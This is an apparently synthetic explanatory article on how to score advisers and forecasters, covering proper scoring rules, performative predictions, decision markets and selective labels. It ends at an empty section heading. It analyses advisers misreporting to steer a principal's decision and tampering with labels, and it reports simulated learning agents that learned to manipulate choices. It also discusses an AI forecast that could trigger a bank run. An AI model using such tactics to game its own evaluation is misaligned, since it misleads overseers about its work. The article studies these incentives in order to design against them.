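# Choosing what to score advisers against: outcomes, randomized trials, proxies, peer reports, evidence, combined labels and joint scores

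## What is a label, and why should it lie outside the adviser's control?

People and institutions regularly pay for advice about things they cannot yet see, such as tomorrow's weather or the prospects of an investment. To pay more for good advice than for bad, the buyer, whom economists call the principal, has to compare the advice with something. The usual method is a scoring rule, a formula announced in advance that computes a payment from the adviser's forecast and a value recorded later, called the label. Most of the classic theory concerns the formula, but even a good formula can still reward bad advice if the label is poor. Labels can come from many sources besides a record of what happened.

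Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters hedged or ended up "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not push forecasters in any undesirable direction. In a letter, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled his 1956 paper about paying a weatherman for advice, where the first problem was to get the weatherman to state his actual probabilities.

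### The firm, the adviser and the label

Suppose a firm, the principal, must move a critical computer system to new machines, and can follow plan A or plan B. It hires an adviser, who studies both plans and correctly concludes that A has a 0.5 chance of succeeding and B a 0.25 chance. The firm will read the adviser's report, choose a plan, and settle the adviser's pay afterwards.

The target is whether a plan would succeed, which is what the firm wants to know. The label is what somebody records, 1 for success or 0 for failure. The label can differ from the target. If the firm records 1 whenever the new system passes a test on Monday morning, a system that passes and then collapses on Thursday gets a label of 1 even though it failed.

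Someone may have tampered with a weather sensor in Paris in April 2026 to win bets. Traders on the betting platform Polymarket had staked money on the day's temperature in the city, and the bets were settled by the reading of an automatic sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that users had won bets on unexpected temperature spikes twice that month. The contracts drew roughly $1.4 million, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), and the French weather service filed a complaint for tampering after its technicians inspected the station. NPR (2026) reported that people on online forums suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, while the authorities were still investigating. If the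 forums were right, someone changed the recorded temperature by warming the air around the sensor, without changing the weather in Paris.

### Why truth pays when the label stays put

Write q for the probability the adviser reports, y for the label (1 or 0), and p for the probability the adviser actually believes. The Brier score, in the form now common, is

−(q − y)²

so a perfect forecast earns 0 and the worst possible one earns −1. (The firm can add a flat fee to keep the payments positive, which changes nothing about which report pays best.) The label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the adviser expects

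−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The adviser cannot change the first term on the right. The second term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so reporting p gives the highest expected score. If the firm carries out plan B, an adviser who honestly reported 0.25 expects a score of −0.1875, and one who inflated the figure to 0.5 expects −0.25.

The expected logarithmic score is also highest when the adviser reports q = p. The score is ln q if the plan succeeds and ln(1 − q) if it fails, so its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of that expression in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it. For plan B, the expected score is about −0.56 for the honest report and −0.69 for the inflated one. Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score has no lower bound, so an adviser who gives a plan no chance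 of success scores minus infinity if it succeeds.

Some sensible-looking formulas don't behave like this. Suppose the firm paid 1 minus the absolute difference between q and y. For plan B, the adviser would then expect 0.75 − 0.5q, which is 0.625 for the honest report of 0.25 and 0.75 for a report of 0. The adviser would do best by reporting 0 for any plan with less than an even chance of success and 1 for any plan with more than an even chance.

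Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they truly believe, and strictly proper if any other report lowers it. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard treatment and traces the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, and they reward knowledge as well as honesty. Brier's original version was a penalty from 0 to 2, which he calculated for ten real forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts' average penalty was 0.19. Someone who knew only the overall frequency and forecast 0.3 every time would have averaged 0.42.

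Properness depends on assumptions, including one about the adviser's attitude to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) considers an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success and is paid 100 × (1 − (q − y)²), where q is the reported probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest report pays 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, for an average of 81.25, while reporting 0.5 pays 75 for certain. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst will report 0.5, which gives the investor no information. Properness also doesn't guarantee that the adviser will do the research, because the gain from being informed may be too small to justify the effort. Both problems come from the adviser's preferences and the size of the payments, and a designer who knows the preferences can correct the formula.

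The most important assumption about labels is that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", as McCarthy put it in 1956 (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). This assumption is reasonable for rain, but odd for a firm that buys a forecast in order to decide what to do, because its decision may affect the event.

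### Two paths out of a report

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) distinguishes two ways a report can have effects. One is by influencing the principal's decision. The firm reads 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B and picks A. It paid for advice to guide that choice, so a safeguard that kept the report away from the decision would make the advice worthless.

The adviser's report can also influence the label that sets the adviser's own pay, and this can easily happen by accident. The engineer who certifies the migration may have read the adviser's confident report beforehand, or may use a checklist that came from it. Della Penna is mainly concerned with institutions that have a language model read the reports, choose the provider, judge the work and set the payments in one call. Splitting this into a "decision" call and an "evaluation" call does not help if the evaluation call still receives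 the adviser's report or a summary of it.

A label is external if, once the decision is fixed, it is produced without using the scored adviser's own report. The decision is held fixed because the report may legitimately determine which plan the firm runs, and so which plan the label is about. As a rough test, the firm can imagine two different reports that would both have led it to choose A. If the same migration, with the same logs and outages, could be labeled a success after one report and a failure after the other, the label is not external.

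An adviser who cannot influence the label may still have a reason to misreport. For example, an adviser whose brother-in-law would get the contract for plan B has a reason to overstate B's merits. Boutilier (2012) studies experts with an interest in the decision and finds that this interest usually gives them an incentive to misreport. To outweigh that incentive, the score has to be worth more to the adviser than the contract.

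### The smallest case of a movable label

For plan A alone, the true chance is 1/2. With a fixed label, an adviser who honestly reports 1/2 has an expected Brier score of −1/4. Reporting 1/2 + ε instead, for some small ε, would lower the expected score by ε².

Now let the report leak. Della Penna supposes that a report of 1/2 + ε also shifts the probability of a label of 1 to 1/2 + ε, perhaps because a confident forecast leads the certifying engineer to wave through borderline results. The report now matches the label's new probability exactly, so the adviser expects

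−(1/2 + ε)(1/2 − ε) = −1/4 + ε².

The expected score now rises by ε² instead of falling by ε². It goes from −0.25 to −0.24 when ε is 0.1, and to −0.16 when ε is 0.3, although the plan still works half the time.

The adviser gains by making the label more predictable. An honest forecast of a fair coin toss scores badly through no fault of the forecaster, and an adviser who can load the coin avoids that penalty. The logarithmic score creates the same incentive, with a gain of roughly 2ε². The firm's records would not reveal the problem. Over many migrations, 60 per cent of the plans that the adviser rated at 0.6 would carry a label of 1, so a firm that checked forecasts against labels would conclude that the adviser was good.

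A gain of 0.01 may seem too small to worry about. Under some other payment formulas, though, the gain grows in proportion to ε rather than to its square, and how much leakage a scheme can bear depends on the formula. The influence can also be much larger than a nudge to an engineer. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money or leave it according to what they read. If the paper prints a probability q, the chance of a run becomes

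q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Printing a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 produces exactly that chance of a run. The expected Brier scores of these three accurate forecasts are −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09, so the score does not favor a probably safe bank over a probably ruined one. A forecast of 1 has a better expected score than any of them, −0.054, and is the best report available to the adviser. It is inaccurate, because printing it raises the chance of a run to 0.946 rather than 1, and it probably ruins the bank.

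The label in this story is genuine, since the run either happens or does not, but the forecast can influence it through readers' decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring formula does not solve this problem in general. For every strictly proper score, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter such manipulation, but it constructs a class of scores that does deter it in a model with audits.

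Part of the solution is to ask what would happen under each action, which is why the adviser in the firm's case gives one forecast per plan. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and suppose distancing always works and infections always climb without it. Then no single forecast can be right, because a high one leads to distancing and few infections, while a low one leads to no distancing and many infections. A pair of forecasts, "many without distancing, few with it", is right whatever the officials do. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. It fails if, for example, the engineers read the adviser's 0.5 for plan A and become discouraged. Even with a forecast for each plan, the firm will carry out only one and never see how the other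 would have gone, which is enough to make ordinary proper scoring fail again.

### Seven places to get a label

Della Penna sorts the possible sources of a label into seven groups, though most of the mechanisms are older than his grouping. For the firm, the groups would look like this.

- The observed outcome: the firm carries out a plan and records whether it succeeded.
- A randomized outcome: the firm lets a lottery with known odds pick the plan, so that every forecast has some chance of facing a test.
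- A proxy: the firm scores the forecasts against something measurable that tends to go with success, such as an independent audit of each plan.
- A peer report: the firm scores one adviser's forecast against what another adviser says.
- An evidence-based label: a judge, or a rule fixed in advance, decides the matter from test logs and documents that the participants submit.
- A hybrid label: the firm computes one value from several of these, for instance hidden tests together with an audit and the other advisers' opinions.
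- A joint score: the firm pays each adviser according to how much better or worse they did than their rivals.

The last is a way of computing pay rather than a label, since the firm may still need an outcome to compare the rivals on. It belongs in the list because it addresses the same problem by changing what an adviser gains from steering the decision.

Della Penna asks of any label what it is, who can influence it, and how its imperfections affect the adviser's incentives. A firm with a system to move also needs to ask when the label will be known, what it will cost, and what happens if the advisers coordinate. The label may measure whether the system passes Monday's test, when the firm's target is a year of steady service. The adviser may be able to influence the label, but so can the certifying engineer and the firm itself, which pays less when the label disagrees with the report. If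 the label takes three years to arrive, the adviser may want the money sooner or may have left the business. The auditors charge a fee, but a lottery that sends the firm down plan B, with half the chance of success, may cost a good deal more. And if the firm scores two consultants against each other, they can agree to report 0.9 for plan B, match perfectly, and both be paid in full.

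## When is observing the outcome enough?

Often the principal can simply wait and see. A shop that pays for a forecast of whether a cargo will arrive by Friday can read the date off the port's log, and an investor who pays for a forecast of a company's profit can wait for the audited accounts. Della Penna calls direct verification the easy case, because the label is the target itself and the adviser has little chance to influence how anyone records it. (A recorded event that misses part of what the principal cares about is only a proxy.)

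Honest forecasts earn the highest expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule if three conditions hold. The principal must see the outcome whatever the adviser reports, the report must not change the chance of that outcome, and the adviser must have no stake in what the principal decides. Forecasts of rain meet all three conditions for most forecasters. So do forecasts of whether a plan will succeed, if the firm commits to the plan before reading them, but they then come too late to help the firm choose.

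A small investor can tell what any share would have earned, including those they decided against, because the exchange publishes every share's price and the investor's own orders hardly move it. The investor can therefore pay for recommendations as well as forecasts, by giving the adviser a fraction of what the recommended share would have earned. Della Penna shows that an adviser paid this way does best to recommend the most valuable option, whether or not the principal takes it.

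The firm with a computer system to move has no such price list for the plan it turns down.

### Talking the firm out of the better plan

The adviser believes that A has a 0.5 chance of success and B a 0.25 chance. Suppose the firm always runs the plan with the higher forecast and scores only the forecast for that plan. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm published an example with these numbers in 2010, and Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, works through it with the logarithmic score. If the adviser is honest, the firm runs A, and the adviser expects

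0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the adviser reports 0.2 for A and still 0.25 for B, the firm runs B, and the adviser expects

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The adviser gains 0.131 by talking the firm out of the better plan, and the firm loses half its chance of success. The adviser is not penalized for the lie, because the firm never runs A and so cannot check the 0.2 against a result. Any forecast for A below 0.25 would have worked as well. The forecast for B was honest, so an auditor reviewing years of such migrations would find that plans rated at 0.25 succeeded about a quarter of the time.

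The adviser prefers B because its result is easier to predict. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast of p has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is worst when p is a half. The adviser therefore wants the firm to run the plan whose chance of success is farthest from a half. Sometimes that is also the better plan, as with chances of 0.9 and 0.7. But when the two chances add up to less than 1, the worse plan is more predictable, so the adviser's interests conflict with the firm's. For example, the adviser would rather the firm run a plan with a 0.2 chance than one with a 0.7 chance.

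Simulated advisers can learn this trick by trial and error. In the simulations of *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), single agents learned to forecast for a principal who always took the action that looked best. Some became more or less honest, but others, with different starting settings, manipulated the choice much as Othman and Sandholm had expected.

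### Symmetric scores and how to escape them

Othman and Sandholm also proved that no symmetric scoring rule is "quasi-strictly proper" when a single adviser reports to a principal who always takes the action with the most attractive forecast and sees only that action's outcome. Under a quasi-strictly proper rule, the adviser's best reports would always lead to the best action and give its true chances, and honesty about the other actions would not harm the adviser.

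A score is symmetric if swapping the names "success" and "failure" throughout would leave the pay unchanged. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric. The firm can avoid the theorem's conclusion by using an asymmetric score, such as the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 if the plan it runs succeeds. For any given plan, the forecast doesn't affect the bonus, so the score is still strictly proper. But an honest adviser now expects −p(1 − p) + p = p², which rises with p, the plan's chance of success.

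| Reports for A and B | Plan the firm runs | Expected log score | Expected Brier score | Expected Brier score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | A | −0.693 | −0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | B | −0.562 | −0.188 | 0.063 |

With the bonus, the adviser shares the firm's interest in success, so the firm has to specify its interests. That is easy if a migration can only succeed or fail. If it can also finish late or lose a week's invoices, the firm must assign a value to each result in advance. Hudson considers this a serious obstacle because people find it hard to specify their values. Hudson instead keeps the score symmetric and makes several advisers compete.

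When there are many possible results, the firm can pay the adviser in proportion to the value of the result, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020. The adviser then has a reason to recommend the best plan but no reason to forecast its result accurately, since reporting 0.9 for A pays the same as reporting 0.5. Boeken and colleagues correct this by adding a small proper score for the forecast of the plan that the firm runs. They assume that the forecast affects the result only through the choice of plan, and that the firm knows a minimum gap between the expected values of any two plans. The added score must be no larger than that gap, so that the adviser never gains by promoting a worse plan. Suppose success is worth 1, the gap is at least 0.2, and the firm adds 0.2 × (1 − (q − y)²), where q is the forecast and y is the result. The adviser expects 0.65 for honestly reporting 0.5 for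 A, 0.62 for reporting 0.9, and 0.41 for persuading the firm to choose B.

The adviser can still report any figure below 0.5 for B without losing pay. Boeken and colleagues prove that this gap is unavoidable when the firm always chooses the plan that looks best. Under any proper score, the forecast for an unused plan can affect the adviser's pay only by influencing which plan the firm runs.

These repairs also depend on knowing how the firm turns forecasts into a decision. Suppose plan B is much cheaper, and the board will choose it if its forecast reaches 0.3 and choose A otherwise. Under the plain Brier score, an honest adviser gets A and has an expected score of −0.25, while one who reports 0.3 for B gets B and has an expected score of −0.19. This time the forecast for the plan the firm runs is wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper score prevents such misreporting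 under every decision rule. Giving every plan some chance of selection helps only if the firm also corrects the score for those chances.

They offer another remedy for principals who face the same choice many times. An adviser who steers the choice does so to reduce the p(1 − p) part of the expected Brier penalty, (q − p)² + p(1 − p). If the firm uses a plan n times on the strength of one forecast, and a fraction f of the attempts succeed, it can charge the adviser

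(f − q)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals (q − p)² for any n of at least 2. An adviser who inflates the report for B to 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.0025, while an honest one expects none. But an adviser who understates A at 0.2 and reports B honestly at 0.25 also expects none. The method removes the reason to understate A but gives the adviser no reason to report it truthfully. A firm with only one system to move can't use the method at all.

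Uncertainty about the other advisers can sometimes make up for the missing outcomes. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), several people report at the same time on who deserves a loan. The lender follows a fixed rule, but the reporters don't know what the others have said, so they can't be sure whom the lender will choose. Each forecast therefore has some chance of being tested. If the reporters share a prior belief and some technical conditions hold, honest reporting is strictly best. The scheme would be less secure if the reporters could see one another's answers.

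### Loans refused and calls screened out

The same gap appears in historical records even when nobody has lied, and statisticians call it the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives bail, lending and hiring as examples. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If loan officers refused people for unrecorded reasons, such as evasive answers in an interview, then borrowers and refused applicants with identical files may differ a great deal in how likely they are to repay. An adviser who forecasts well for approved applicants may forecast very poorly for the rest, and a larger sample of approved loans would not reveal this.

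The bank can learn more if its loan officers differ in leniency. Suppose it assigns applicants at random to two officers. The strict officer approves 50 of every 100 applicants, and 45 of them repay. The lenient officer approves 80 of every 100, and 66 of them repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have, plus 30 more, then 21 of those 30 repay, or 70 per cent. The 90 per cent repayment rate among the strict officer's borrowers would have been too high an estimate for those 30.

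Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of officers as what economists call an instrumental variable, something that changes who gets selected but has no other effect on the result. It must satisfy three conditions:

- The officers differ in how readily they approve similar applicants.
- The assignment has nothing to do with the applicants' hidden qualities.
- The officer affects the recorded result only by approving or refusing the loan.

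Their formula also recovers the repayment rate of the whole pool, including refused applicants, if we further assume that the hidden traits that make an applicant's approval more dependent on the choice of officer are unrelated to the chance of repayment. In this example it gives 21/30, again 70 per cent. This assumption is demanding because competent officers approve the safest applicants first, and Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions for exact recovery too strong.

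Without that assumption, the bank can still calculate a range for the repayment rate. Of the lenient officer's 100 applicants, 66 repaid, 14 defaulted and 20 never got a loan, so the rate for the whole pool is between 66 and 86 per cent. The strict officer's records give a wider range, from 45 to 95 per cent, so they do not narrow the estimate. Chen and colleagues derive the narrowest such ranges, then train classifiers to perform well even if the true value is at the unfavorable end.

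Even a lenient officer's decisions provide no outcomes for applicants whom every officer refuses. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, study a similar problem at hotlines for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate with a home visit. If every worker screens out a certain kind of call, the agency never observes what an investigation would have led to. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from the workers' decisions where the workers are consistent, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. This assumes that consistent workers are right, but they may share a bias, and the records alone aren't enough to tell which is true. The recorded outcomes may also be misleading, because a home visit may itself reduce the risk to the child.

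All this assumes that the people who made the past decisions were not trying to influence the evaluation. The loan officers did not choose borrowers to make anyone's forecasts look good, but Othman and Sandholm's adviser steers the firm for that purpose.

### Judging a decision maker against a rival

Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, considers people who know they are building a track record. In each round, a government chooses an option, an opposition recommends one, and the public sees only the result of the government's choice. One of the two knows everything the other knows, plus enough more to improve the expected result by at least a fixed amount each round. Both care only about winning the public's verdict. The public scores each round with a fixed formula and picks the winner from the average score, a procedure Babichenko calls a scoring test.

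If the two sides choose at the same moment, some scoring test will identify the better-informed side in the long run, even if the options change from round to round. If one side responds to the other's choice, no scoring test can do so in general. This is a problem in politics, where the opposition usually responds to what the government has announced. When the only choice is whether to accept a risky project or stay with a safe alternative, a scoring test can identify the better-informed side if the opposition speaks first, but not if the government does.

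Identifying the better-informed side also leads to worse decisions. With two options, no scoring test can identify that side and also secure more than half the welfare that the best decisions would bring, which a government could achieve by tossing a coin. Babichenko's assumption that both sides care only about the test is extreme, and a government that also wanted good results would probably do better. But the strategic behavior is also useful, because if both sides simply chose what they thought best, the public could not tell from its records whether the opposition's advice would have worked out better.

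### When the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose the firm has settled on plan A and asks only for the chance that the work will be finished by Friday. Whatever the adviser reports, the firm will find out whether it was. But the engineers also read the forecast, and a confident one encourages them, which can affect whether they finish on time. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things can affect which, an accurate forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast doesn't directly affect the result.

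Suppose that when the forecast is q, the chance of finishing on time is 0.7 + 0.2(q − 0.7), so raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance by two. The only accurate forecast is 0.7, which has an expected Brier score of −0.21. A forecast of about 0.77 raises the chance to 0.71 and gives the highest expected score, −0.207. The adviser gains very little, but the firm receives a forecast about five points too high.

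Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the usual case. If the relation between forecast and outcome is smooth and drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out distribution, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never accurate, except perhaps when it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also show that for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from a half. In the firm's case this limit is 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05, which is also the adviser's actual error. A principal who knows that forecasts have little influence can therefore treat them as approximately accurate. In the paper's simulations of 948 random environments with five possible outcomes each, the distance between the reported and actual probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the environments.

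For events with two outcomes, a different score can make the error as small as the principal likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the payments become absurdly uneven. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an expert stands to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and they prove that every score with this guarantee has similarly uneven stakes. If several forecasts would be accurate, as with a bank run that a newspaper can help to cause or prevent, the adviser will still favor the highest or the lowest of them. With three outcomes, no proper score can provide this guarantee, because under any such score some environments produce errors at least roughly proportional to the forecast's influence.

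A firm that trains its own forecasting program can instead take the results that followed the last forecast as given, fit the next forecast to them, and repeat. If the first forecast is 0.5, the engineers' chance of finishing on time is 0.66. Forecasting 0.66 raises the chance to 0.692, forecasting 0.692 raises it to 0.698, and the sequence settles at 0.7. The program never takes account of its own effect on the engineers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such procedures lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions, and that prices in a prediction market come close to accuracy if each trader has little weight. A human adviser paid by the Brier score would still report 0.77.

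### When a forecast is also a request for permission

An adviser may misreport even if the outcome is easy to observe and the forecast cannot change it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies agents who report their own chance of success to a principal, who then decides whether to let them proceed. In the firm's case, the agent could be a contractor who wants to carry out the migration. The firm pays the contractor according to the forecast's Brier score and gains from any job with a better than 0.4 chance of success. Approval is worth 0.09 to the contractor, in the same units as the score.

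The obvious policy of approving every forecast of 0.4 or more would approve every contractor whose real chance is above 0.1. A contractor whose real chance is exactly 0.1 faces an expected penalty of (0.4 − 0.1)², or 0.09, for reporting 0.4, which is exactly what approval is worth. With any better chance, the penalty for reporting 0.4 is less than the value of approval.

If the firm puts the bar at 0.7 instead, a contractor with a chance below 0.4 would lose more by exaggerating than approval is worth. Contractors between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, those above 0.7 tell the truth, and the firm approves exactly the jobs it should. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve report. They prove that one exists for every well-behaved strictly proper score, however good or bad the contractors are as a group, provided approval is not worth too much to the contractors. In this example, its value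 must stay below 0.36, which is what a contractor with a chance of 0.4 would lose by claiming certainty. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because its penalty for false certainty is unlimited. The firm could also replace the abrupt bar with a probability of approval that rises in a straight line from zero at 0.55 to one at 0.7. If the probability rose more gradually, the firm would make some mistakes.

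The firm gets the right approvals but loses some information. A forecast of 0.7 now means only that the real chance is between 0.4 and 0.7, which would mislead an insurer who used it to set a premium. A firm that wanted usable forecasts could make the probability of approval equal to the reported chance. Every forecast not near 1 would then be too high by 0.045, which anyone could subtract, but the firm would approve a contractor with a 0.2 chance about a quarter of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such straight-line rules are never the best for a principal who wants to approve the right people, so the principal's best policy causes the misreporting. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) likewise finds that, among fixed rules that approve more readily as reported confidence rises, the principal's best choice is a sharp threshold, and that this threshold causes the misreporting.

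In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, the contractor is penalized for an inaccurate forecast whether or not the firm approves the job, so the firm must see an outcome either way. If nobody attempts the migration without approval, the firm has no outcome to score a refused contractor against and would have to recalculate the bar of 0.7.

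## Can choosing at random make every forecast testable?

The firm can give its adviser a reason to forecast honestly for both plans by using a lottery to choose between them. The lottery can strongly favor the plan with the higher forecast, as long as each plan has some chance of being chosen. The firm scores the forecast for the chosen plan and divides that score by the probability the plan had in the lottery.

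*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) identifies which scores are proper for each way of turning one expert's forecasts into a choice, including random ways. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to groups of experts. It compares the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant favors some questions, students will neglect the rest. To make them study everything, the assistant must give every question some chance of being graded, and must give more weight to the ones that are rarely graded.

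### Why the division works

Suppose the lottery picks A with probability a and B with probability b. Write S(A) for the score the adviser expects from the forecast for A if the firm runs A, and S(B) for the same thing with B. The adviser's expected score is

a × S(A)/a + b × S(B)/b
= S(A) + S(B).

The odds cancel out, so the adviser can still change them through its report but gains nothing from it. It can only try to make each forecast score as well as possible, and under a strictly proper score that means reporting honestly on both plans.

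Suppose the firm has a 99 per cent chance of running the plan with the higher forecast. With the logarithmic score, an honest adviser expects −0.693 for A and −0.562 for B, a total of −1.255. Reporting 0.2 for A still makes B the favorite, but it lowers the expected score for A to −0.916 and the total to −1.479. This lie raised the adviser's expected score by 0.131 when the firm always ran the favorite, but now lowers it by 0.223. Choosing at random lowers the firm's chance of success by 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.25), or 0.0025.

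The firm can't leave any plan out of the lottery. If it will certainly run A, two advisers who agree about A but disagree about B expect the same score from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove that every plan needs a positive probability of being chosen if several advisers forecast in turn. There are exceptions with a single adviser, but they are too rare to be much use.

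The firm can read the forecasts before it sets the odds of choosing each plan, and the adviser doesn't have to know those odds. The adviser only has to believe that every plan has some chance of being chosen and that the firm will divide the score by the odds it actually used.

### Small chances and large payments

With a 1 per cent chance of running B, the firm multiplies any score earned on B by 100. An honest adviser scores about −0.7 if A comes up, −29 if B comes up and the plan fails, and −139 if B comes up and the plan succeeds. The standard deviation of the adviser's score is about 7.3, more than thirty times what the adviser would lose by lying. Risk-averse advisers may well refuse these terms, and even ordinary proper scores can fail to encourage them to be honest.

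If the firm wants to pay only positive sums, it can pay $1,000 × (1 − (q − y)²) divided by the chance of choosing the plan it ran, where q is the forecast and y is the result. Honest advice then costs about $1,560 on average, whatever the chance of choosing each plan. The largest payment comes when the firm runs B and B fails.

| Chance of running B | Success probability the firm gives up | Payment if B runs and fails |
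|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.025 | $9,375 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | $93,750 |
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | $937,500 |

Cutting the losses from bad decisions to a tenth makes the largest payment to the adviser ten times as large. A firm that can spend at most $10,000 on advice has to run the worse plan nearly one time in ten.

Rare tests also slow down programs that learn from their scores. Hudson points out that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. When the probabilities are large enough to be practical, programs do learn to report honestly, at least in simulation. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, agents that each held part of the information quickly learned to report accurately when a lottery made the choice, and the group learned as efficiently as a single agent with all the information.

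### Will the firm really run the worse plan?

When the lottery selects B, the adviser has already told the firm that A is twice as likely to work. Chen and colleagues admit that a promise to run B anyway may not be credible. If the adviser expects the firm to overrule every such draw, lying again has a better expected score than honesty (−0.568 versus −0.700).

The adviser might also think that the firm will keep its promise some of the time. With these numbers, honest reporting is the adviser's best choice only if the adviser puts the chance of the firm keeping its promise above about 60 per cent. At 50 per cent, the adviser would do better to report about one third for both plans, with a slightly higher figure for B.

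Hudson also notes that people may not know the odds of their own decisions. A board that decides by discussion can't tell whether B had a 1 or a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, so it doesn't know whether to multiply the score by 100 or by 20. A public draw by an outsider would fix the odds and make it more embarrassing to ignore the result.

Some plans are too dangerous to put in a lottery. Suppose plan C wipes the old machines before copying the data and would almost certainly cost the firm $100 million. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of running it would cost $1,000 on average, and would turn a $1,000 score into a payment of $100 million. The firm should rule C out before it asks for forecasts. It then cannot test anything the adviser says about C, including a claim that C is safe.

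A principal who makes many small decisions can more easily tolerate lotteries. A bank could randomly choose one in every hundred applicants its officers would have refused, lend to them, and count each result a hundred times. On average, this gives the right repayment rate for refused applicants without assuming anything about how strict and lenient officers differ, but the bank makes some bad loans in the process.

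### Several forecasters in one market

The method of Chen and colleagues also works in a decision market, where many people forecast in turn. Each person revises the current forecasts and earns the score of the new forecasts minus the score of the old ones.

In their example, a company must invest in solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but the last forecaster believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If the company always picks the option with the higher forecast, an honest correction makes it choose wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the forecaster also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. With a lottery and the division, an honest forecaster expects the same 2/9, and the false claim about wind would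 lower that expected payment by 8/25.

A lottery isn't enough unless the firm also divides the score by the odds of the action it chose. Chen and Kash describe a score that is strictly proper for a single expert when the principal picks each action with a probability proportional to its forecast. Suppose a market uses this score without the division, the current forecasts for A and B are 0.5 and 0.25, and the next trader agrees with them. The trader expects to gain nothing by leaving them alone, but about 0.03 by changing both to 0.375, which would make the firm equally likely to choose A or B. The trader gains because the new odds lower the expected score of the previous forecasts. When the firm divides by the odds, changing them no longer affects that expected score.

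*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the method into a market for shares, which traders may find more familiar than announcing probabilities. If the firm runs B and it succeeds, a share in B's success pays $1 divided by the chance that the lottery picks B. Otherwise it pays nothing. If that chance is 1 per cent, the share pays $100 on success. A trader who thinks B has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding if run values the share at 0.01 × 0.25 × $100, or 25 cents, so the price in cents can serve as a forecast in per cent.

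Traders expect the same profit as under the scoring version, but some of the risk shifts from them to the market's creator. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, a trader buys three shares, which moves one forecast for the first action from 0.5 to 0.88 and one for the second from 0.5 to 0.73. The shares cost about $2.05, which is the most the trader can lose. If the second action has a 1 per cent chance of being picked, making the same forecasts under the scoring version could cost the trader $62. But the creator could now lose about $98 instead of $38, and because traders may buy any number of shares, the creator can't know in advance how much money to set aside. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers, who wouldn't need any opinion about the actions themselves, could take on the risk of which action the lottery picks.

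### Running every plan

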